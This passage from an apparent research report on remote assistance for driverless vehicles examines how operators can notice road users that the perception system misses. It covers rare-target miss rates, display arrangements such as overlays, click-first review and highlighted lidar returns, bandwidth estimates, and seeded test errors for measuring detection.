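If attention follows these scores, a new operator spends 27% of it on cross-checking and an experienced one spends 12%. At two looks per second, a 28-second request allows 56 looks, of which the new operator uses about 15 for cross-checking and the experienced operator about seven. Matching one object takes at least two looks, one at each view, so the new operator can check all seven road users on the invented street with the van, while the experienced one can check only three. If the experienced operator also comes to value cross-checking less, and V drops from 0.7 to 0.4, the score falls to zero and the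 model predicts no cross-checking.

People may be worse at noticing something they have never encountered than the SEEV model predicts. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots' miss rates differed more between first and later surprises than the model predicted, although highway displays could explain part of that. They also used the extended model to predict that a pilot flying alone and monitoring a cockpit display of nearby traffic would miss 52% of the most surprising events outside the window, and 83% while also dealing with an engine failure. Although these figures are forecasts rather than measurements, they illustrate how a display that adds information can make people miss something elsewhere.

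Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested two of the four factors more directly. They had 33 students watch six dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. The students looked more at the dials that changed quickly. On the average trend, the fastest dial got about 15 percentage points more of their viewing time than the slowest.

This was partly because participants had learned which dials to expect movement from, and partly because they noticed fast pointers in their peripheral vision. When the researchers hid everything except the area around where a participant was looking, participants spread their attention more evenly and caught 31% of the crossings, down from 47%.

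Operators can't notice an object the system missed in the object view because it isn't shown there, but they can notice it in the video out of the corner of their eye, for example when a pedestrian walks past a stopped vehicle. Keeping the video close to whatever they look at most therefore probably helps, even if they rarely compare the two views deliberately.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* summarises the best-known demonstration, a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched baggage images for dangerous items. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

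*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites laboratory miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most one image in ten contains a target. It also cites rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These targets are often faint or well hidden, so rarity is probably only part of the reason people miss them.

The effect also applies to road hazards. In Song and Wolfe (2024), *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, drivers who watched videos of road situations missed rare hazards, even very dangerous ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a pedestrian in the vehicle's path will be too alarming to overlook.

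People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rare. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants responded to a hazard in 0.28 seconds on average when every trial contained one, and in 1.67 seconds when half did. A car at 50 km/h travels about 19 m in the extra 1.39 seconds. The figures come from two separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

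People may miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before reporting something they seldom find. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review experiments on this shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Both explanations suggest that operators may miss the automation's errors if its display nearly always agrees with the video, because they have little reason to suspect an error and little to keep them interested.

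A related problem is vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something over a long period. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older vigilance experiments also suggest people find rare items less often, but that those experiments used signals that appeared briefly. In medical screening, the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A remote assistant whose vehicle has stopped is more like the screening reader, while someone who continuously monitors moving vehicles is more like the participants in the vigilance experiments.

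How performance changes over a full shift of remote assistance is still unknown. The Karlsruhe sessions lasted about 45 to 50 minutes, and those run by Colley and colleagues lasted about 80. Both research teams warn that their results do not cover longer periods, and some of the companies' staff work 12-hour shifts.

Misses of rare targets are hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to take longer. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on whether participants had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. Training operators with real omissions might similarly reduce misses but cause more unnecessary stops.

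### How many hours does it take to catch one omission?

Let *p* be the share of requests in which the raw feed shows a relevant road user who is missing from the object view. Let *h* be the share of those people whom the operator also misses, and *t* the time spent comparing the views in each request. The average comparison time for each omission caught is:

T = t / [p(1 − h)]

Suppose each comparison takes 10 seconds. An *h* of 40% matches the laboratory rate for rare targets, and 80% is a pessimistic alternative. The values of *p* are assumptions.

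| Requests with a visible, relevant omission | Comparison time per catch if h = 40% | Comparison time per catch if h = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46 hours | 139 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 463 hours | 1,389 hours |

In the middle row, an operator who misses 40% of omissions goes through about 16,700 requests for each omission they catch. At 100 requests per shift, that is about 167 shifts, or most of a working year. The operator would have had very little practice recognising a dangerous mismatch by the time one appeared.

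Operators would dismiss so many harmless mismatches between the sensor feed and the object view that the next one would be easy to ignore. Kaul and colleagues found that most objects that detectors miss do not matter. If one request in 50 contains a harmless mismatch, such as a parked car missing from the object view, the operator sees about 333 of those for every dangerous omission they catch.

It is still worth forty-six hours of someone's time to keep a car from hitting a pedestrian. But not every catch would prevent a collision, because the vehicle might have detected the person a moment later, or the lidar points might have kept it from moving forward anyway.

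The time per catch also depends on which requests the operator checks. If a company could identify the tenth of its requests that contain half of the omissions, checking only those would cut the time per catch to a fifth, from 46 hours to about nine in the middle row. The other half of the omissions would be in requests the operator doesn't check.

### Bandwidth and delay

A second view also uses network capacity, and how much depends heavily on which view the company adds. The table below gives rough sizes calculated from assumed values, not measured on any company's system. One assumption is that the vehicle can send 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) over the mobile network.

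| Data | Assumptions | Capacity needed | Time to send one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video, one camera | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 24 bits each, 30 frames per second | 1,493 Mbit/s | 5 s |
| Compressed video, one camera | 5 Mbit/s, 30 frames per second | 5 Mbit/s | 17 ms |
| All lidar points | 100,000 points of 6 bytes, 10 sweeps per second | 48 Mbit/s | 480 ms |
| Lidar points on nearby objects only | 5,000 points of 6 bytes, 10 sweeps per second | 2.4 Mbit/s | 24 ms |
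| Object list | 50 objects of 50 bytes, 10 updates per second | 0.2 Mbit/s | 2 ms |

With these figures, a company that already sends one compressed video can add the object list for 4% more capacity. A company that sends only the object list needs 25 times as much to add the video, and more for each extra camera. A full lidar feed would not fit, because each new sweep would begin before the previous one had been sent. The vehicle could send only the points near detected objects, but then the lidar picture would also omit the person beside the van, whom the system has not detected.

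The last column excludes the time needed to encode, transmit and display the data. The companies that reported network delays to Senator Markey did not give separate figures for video and object lists.

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 14,292 km of remote driving in Las Vegas by 25 trainees, who steered using three screens. A safety driver in the car had to correct the trainees' mistakes 183 times, about once every 78 km. Interventions became rarer as the trainees gained experience, so network delay and video quality can't fully explain them. People who watch the road through cameras need practice even when driving is their only task.

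The two views can also disagree when the system has made no mistake, because they reach the screen at different times. If the object list arrives 100 ms before the matching video frame, an oncoming car appears nearly 3 m closer in the object view than in the video when both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h. The interface can avoid this by holding the object list back until the matching frame arrives, but the object view is then as delayed as the video.

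## How can the two views be arranged so that omissions stand out?

On the invented street, a pedestrian steps into the road beside a parked van, and the object view shows nothing there. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 m ahead of the stopped vehicle and the van's open door hides two-thirds of them, so the camera video shows a shoulder and a shoe. With the lidar from the earlier example, a fully visible person at that distance would return about 87 points, so this pedestrian returns about 29.

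The table follows this pedestrian through five ways of arranging the same information.

| Arrangement | What the operator sees beside the van | How the omission can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Separate windows | A shoulder and a shoe in the video, an empty road in the object view | The operator matches the people in one window against those in the other |
| Overlay | The same video, with boxes around the road users on the object list | The operator notices a person without a box |
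| Overlay with an off switch | The video with or without boxes | The operator spots the person, then sees that no box appears when the boxes come back |
| Video first, markings second | Plain video until the operator has clicked on everyone who matters, then boxes | The software finds a click that matches no listed object |
| Highlighted sensor returns | A bright patch of lidar points over the shoulder and shoe | The operator looks at the patch and recognises a person |

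With separate windows or an overlay, the operator has to find the pedestrian and notice that the system has not. If the video comes first, the software can do the comparison, so the operator only has to find the pedestrian. Highlighting also shows the location, so the operator only has to identify what is there.

Separate windows seem to be common in industry. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) reports that Cruise, Motional and Zoox have shown interfaces with a drawn picture of the road and detected objects next to several video streams. Motional and Zoox did not clearly describe such a picture in their letters to Senator Markey.

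### Close together or apart?

According to the proximity compatibility principle, a display should place pieces of information close together if a person has to combine them. Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, dates the principle to 1987 and applies it to displays of aircraft stall conditions.

Catching an omission involves two tasks, so the principle does not settle which arrangement is better. The operator first has to notice a half-hidden person in the video, and extra graphics can make that harder. The operator then has to check whether each person in the video is on the object list, which means combining two sources and so favours an overlay.

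*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate Displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) pooled 82 results from 17 studies. Overlays made people faster at combining information, with no loss of accuracy. Separate displays made them more accurate when they had to concentrate on one source.

The same group then tested a search task that is closer to looking for a pedestrian. In *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), 54 students wore an augmented-reality headset and searched photographs of landscapes for camouflaged soldiers and vehicles. A map lay either on top of the photograph or beside it. People made more search errors with the map on top (d = 0.50, a medium effect), although no map symbol covered a target. On questions about the map itself, they made fewer errors with it on top (d = 0.38).

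Overlays may cause more errors for remote assistants, who mostly use flat monitors. The headset reduced these errors compared with the group's earlier desktop experiment, probably because it showed the map and the photograph at different depths. On the other hand, the map symbols were unrelated to the hidden soldiers, whereas a street overlay draws each box around a real road user. *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays* (Fadden, Wickens and Ververs, 2000), a meta-analysis, found that graphics worked better when they were aligned with the outside scene.

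Fadden and colleagues also found that head-up displays helped pilots with most tasks. One exception was noticing events during the final approach, where pilots did worse with the displays only when the event was entirely unexpected. A pedestrian missing from a display that is nearly always right would be that kind of event.

If a company chooses separate windows, the distance between them may matter less than the difference in viewpoint. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Color Commonality of Overlay Clutter and Information Access Effort*, found no drop in performance from moving two map layers further apart. If the system missed a pedestrian, an object view drawn from the camera's position, instead of from above, would show empty road in the same part of its window where the video shows the pedestrian.

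### Video and maps for robot operators

Robot researchers have compared separate windows with a combined view in much more detail. *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) describes six sets of experiments. The separate design showed the robot's video in one window and a map in another. The combined design showed a 3D map, viewed from above and behind a model of the robot. The live video appeared within this map, on a panel that turned with the camera.

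| Task | People | Separate windows | Combined 3D view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated robot | 32 | 249 s, 237 collisions in total | 212 s, 30 collisions in total |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 8 | 553 s, 83 collisions in total | 270 s, 6 collisions in total |
| Map an unknown room, simulated robot | 60 | 57% did not finish; the rest took 272 s and had 14.9 collisions each | 30% did not finish; the rest took 178 s and had 5.1 collisions each |
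| Look for flags with a movable camera, simulated robot | 88 | 250 s, 6.0 collisions each | 157 s, 0.6 collisions each |
| Identify people in cells within 6 minutes, simulated robot | 18 | 18.1 cells, 8.6 collisions each | 21.1 cells, 4.8 collisions each |

In another experiment, 24 people drove a simulated robot through a maze with the map, the video or both. With separate windows, they were slower with both than with the map alone. With the combined view, adding the video did not hurt their performance. When 21 people drove a real robot through corridors, they did better with both sources in the combined view than with either alone, but with separate windows they were no faster with both than with the video alone. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separate windows compete for the operator's attention.

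The combined view also helped people cope with network delay. With a half-second delay, they finished about as quickly as people using separate windows with no delay.

These large improvements were in driving a robot around obstacles, which is a different task from noticing what the map lacks. The simulated robots built their maps from perfect information, so no wall was missing. The real robot's laser scanned a single flat plane a few inches above the floor, so the map could have omitted a tabletop that was in full view of the camera. The researchers report no test of such an omission, though it would have been a good small-scale version of the missed pedestrian. When people used the real robot to search for hidden objects, the number they found did not differ significantly between the displays, but they identified each one about 10% faster with the combined view.

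A combined view can also hide the raw feed. In *LASSOing HRI*, Drury, Keyes and Yanco asked eight people with search-and-rescue experience to look for victims with two robots. One robot's screen had a 3D map of blue blocks in the centre, and the blocks often covered the video. "I want to look down there, and those blue blocks are blocking my view," one participant complained. The other robot's screen had the video in the centre. Participants showed awareness of the robot's surroundings in 29% of their comments with the video-centred screen and 12% with the map-centred one. The difference was not significant (p = .13), and the robot with the video-centred screen also had lights and a rear camera.

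Participants did not always trust the blue blocks, because they had seen the robot drive "through" some of them. Comparing the map with the robot's actual movements exposed the map's false positives. A solid block over the shoulder and shoe beside the van would instead hide an error, because it would cover the only sign of the omission. Thin outlines are therefore safer than filled shapes, even though coloured figures would make it clearer which person in a crowd the system has missed.

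### Markings that the operator can switch off

Operators who can turn off overlaid graphics can see whatever the graphics cover. *Systems and Methods for Providing an Improved Interface for Remote Assistance Operators* (Ghorbanian-Matloob, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from Uber, describes live video with an overlay whose elements the operator can remove. The overlay can also highlight the problem that the vehicle has reported, and a separate area shows a map.

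In the street scene with the van, the boxes around the bus, the two cars, the cyclist and the pedestrian at the crossing would vanish and reappear when the operator switched them off and on again. Nothing would change around the pedestrian beside the van, so an operator looking there would have a clear sign of the omission without matching two pictures. But the operator has to use the switch, and an omission gives them no reason to do so.

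Using such controls also takes time. In *Data Base Overlay in Electronic Map Design*, Wickens, Kroft and Yeh (2000) had people answer questions about aviation and battlefield maps in five formats, one of which let them remove clutter themselves. That interactive format slowed people down, while highlighting the relevant information generally helped. This suggests that the software should choose when to remove the boxes, if it can pick a useful moment.

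Hiding one view behind the other is probably worse than placing them side by side. Jang and Schunn (2012), in *Performance Benefits of Spatially Distributed Versus Stacked Information on Integration Tasks*, tested 111 undergraduates across two studies. The students combined information faster when the sources were side by side than when they were stacked with only the top one fully visible. Putting the video and the object view on separate tabs would have the same disadvantage, and an operator would also have to remember one picture while looking at the other.

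### Video first, markings second

Leaving the boxes out at the start of a request would be useful because the operator would then look for people before seeing which ones the system has detected.

1. The request opens with plain video, and the vehicle stays where it is.
2. The operator clicks on every road user who could affect the answer and chooses "person" or "vehicle" for each.
3. The software compares the clicks with the object list and stores them, so that the operator cannot quietly drop one later.
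4. The boxes appear. The screen points out any click that has no matching object, and any nearby listed object that the operator did not click on.
5. The operator looks again at both kinds of mismatch before answering.

If the operator clicks on the pedestrian at the crossing and the one beside the van, only the click at the crossing has a match. The shoulder and shoe are right next to the van in the picture, so without the class chosen in step 2, the software might match the second click to the van's box and report no mismatch.

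Simply asking the mammogram readers described earlier to look at the raw image first did not protect them. Holding back the boxes would stop operators from looking at them too soon, and storing the clicks would show whether operators changed their minds after seeing them. None of the remote-assistance experiments described earlier tested this arrangement.

The extra step makes a 28-second request about 27% longer if an operator clicks on five road users at 1.5 seconds each. That delay may be acceptable for a stopped vehicle, but a remote driver does not have time for it. In fog, where boxes helped most in the DLR experiments, the plain video may show almost nothing, so operators would still need to see the boxes before giving their final answer.

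### Highlighting what the object list does not explain

An overlay draws attention to what the system has already found. The display could instead highlight only the sensor returns that do not belong to any listed object. The vehicle could select these returns in four steps.

1. It takes the lidar points that rise above the road surface.
2. It removes the points inside the box of any listed object, plus a small margin.
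3. It removes the points that match walls, poles and other fixed things on its map.
4. It groups the remaining points and keeps the groups that are large enough, last for several sweeps and lie near its intended path. "Near" could mean within 4 m, which is about as far as a person walks in three seconds.

The operator's workstation then draws these groups in a bright colour on the video. Beside the van, it highlights a patch of about 29 points over the shoulder and shoe. It could also highlight the child at the kerb, for whom the detector produced no candidate, if the lidar reaches them.

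The vehicle needs to send only the leftover points. Under the previous section's assumptions, 2,000 points per sweep would take up about 1 Mbit/s, compared with 48 Mbit/s for the full lidar feed.

If the sensor returns nothing, as when the van hides the whole pedestrian, there is nothing to highlight, and that part of the screen looks the same as an empty road. The interface could reduce this problem by shading the blind spots that the occupancy grid already records. The shading would show the operator where someone could be hidden, but not whether anyone was there.

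Before step 1, the ground filter can also remove the points from a person lying in the road. Starting from the unfiltered points would keep them, but bumps, kerbs and patches of road surface would also be highlighted.

The margin in step 2 can hide this pedestrian. Suppose the system has listed the van, and the pedestrian is standing 0.4 m from its side. With a margin of 0.5 m, the software treats most of the pedestrian's points as part of the van and removes them. With a margin of 0.1 m, it keeps them, but the van's open door and mirrors also light up. Step 3 can remove a pedestrian next to a wall in the same way. Misclassified people never light up, because a pedestrian labelled as a static object still has a box that accounts for the points.

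Operators could ignore the highlights if there are too many, though being able to check each one on the video should help, as it did in the alarm experiments.

The closest designs show unexplained sensor returns but do not highlight them. The perception modification tool, which Majstorović and colleagues also describe, shows occupied grid cells with no object on them, but the operator has to find them. Drury and colleagues' video-centred robot had a ring of coloured boxes below the main picture. Each box turned yellow when the sonar or laser measured something about a foot away and red at less than half a foot, whatever it was. The ring turned as the camera panned, so a red box lined up with the obstacle in the video. Some participants used the ring to work out why the robot had stopped. Neither design has a reported test of whether it helps people find an object the system missed.

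Screen designers may remove the raw returns for a reason that doesn't account for objects the system missed. Wolf and Diermeyer asked nine teleoperation experts to rate 57 pieces of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). For the time when a remote assistant is helping the vehicle, camera video averaged 2.0, while an additional sensor feed, such as lidar, and obstacle highlighting each averaged 1.5. They still left the lidar feed out of their prototype, partly because red lines already marked the detected objects. Those lines can't replace lidar points for an object the system has missed.

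Thirty-six people then used the prototype to guide a vehicle through a series of street photographs. They rated the video at 1.75 and obstacle highlighting at 1.53, and four complained of too much information. The photographs contained no moving road users and the study did not test missed objects, so these ratings can't show whether leaving out the lidar did any harm.

### Seeded test errors

Airports use a method that could measure how well any of these arrangements works in daily use. Software adds a fictitious threat, such as a gun, to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the machine reveals that the threat was a test. This gives the airport a detection rate for items that passengers rarely carry, and it gives screeners a reason to keep looking.

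For remote assistance, the simplest equivalent is to hide a correctly detected person from the operator's object view while keeping them on the vehicle's own list. The video needs no editing. A test could run like this:

1. A stopped vehicle requests help. The software picks a listed road user who is in or near the planned path and clearly visible on the video.
2. It removes that person's box or figure from the operator's screen only.
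3. It blocks the vehicle from moving until the test is over, whatever the operator answers.
4. The operator answers. The screen then restores the missing person, reveals the test and asks for a new answer.

If the operator reports a missing person when no test is running, the vehicle stays put and the company treats the report as a real omission.

Live tests are harder to justify here than in an airport because they hide true information about a person in the road, whereas airport tests add a fictitious gun. The test's safety depends entirely on the block in step 3. A company could avoid the risk by mixing recorded requests with live ones. Recordings could also include real omissions from past drives, but operators may behave differently if they can tell that no vehicle is waiting.

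If the software hides only objects that the detector finds easily, the operator will probably find them easily too, and the catch rate will be higher than for real omissions. On the invented street, hiding the pedestrian at the crossing, who has a score of 0.44, would be a more realistic test than hiding the bus, which has a score of 0.93. But a vehicle is also more likely to lose track of someone with a low score, so the hardest cases should be tested on recordings.

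Suppose a company puts a test into one request in 50. An operator who handles 100 requests per shift then gets two tests per shift, or 40 in 20 shifts. If the operator misses 12 of them, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. That estimate is too uncertain for judging one person but useful as feedback. If one request in 10,000 has a real omission, the tests would also make visible omissions about 200 times as common. Operators would probably get better at catching them as a result, so the measured miss rate would apply only while the tests continued.

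A company could use the same tests to compare the arrangements. Under the miss rates and correlation assumed for the direct test described earlier, ten operators would be too few, no matter how many times each was tested. With 40 operators per arrangement, nine tests each would be enough, and at two tests per shift they would finish within five shifts.
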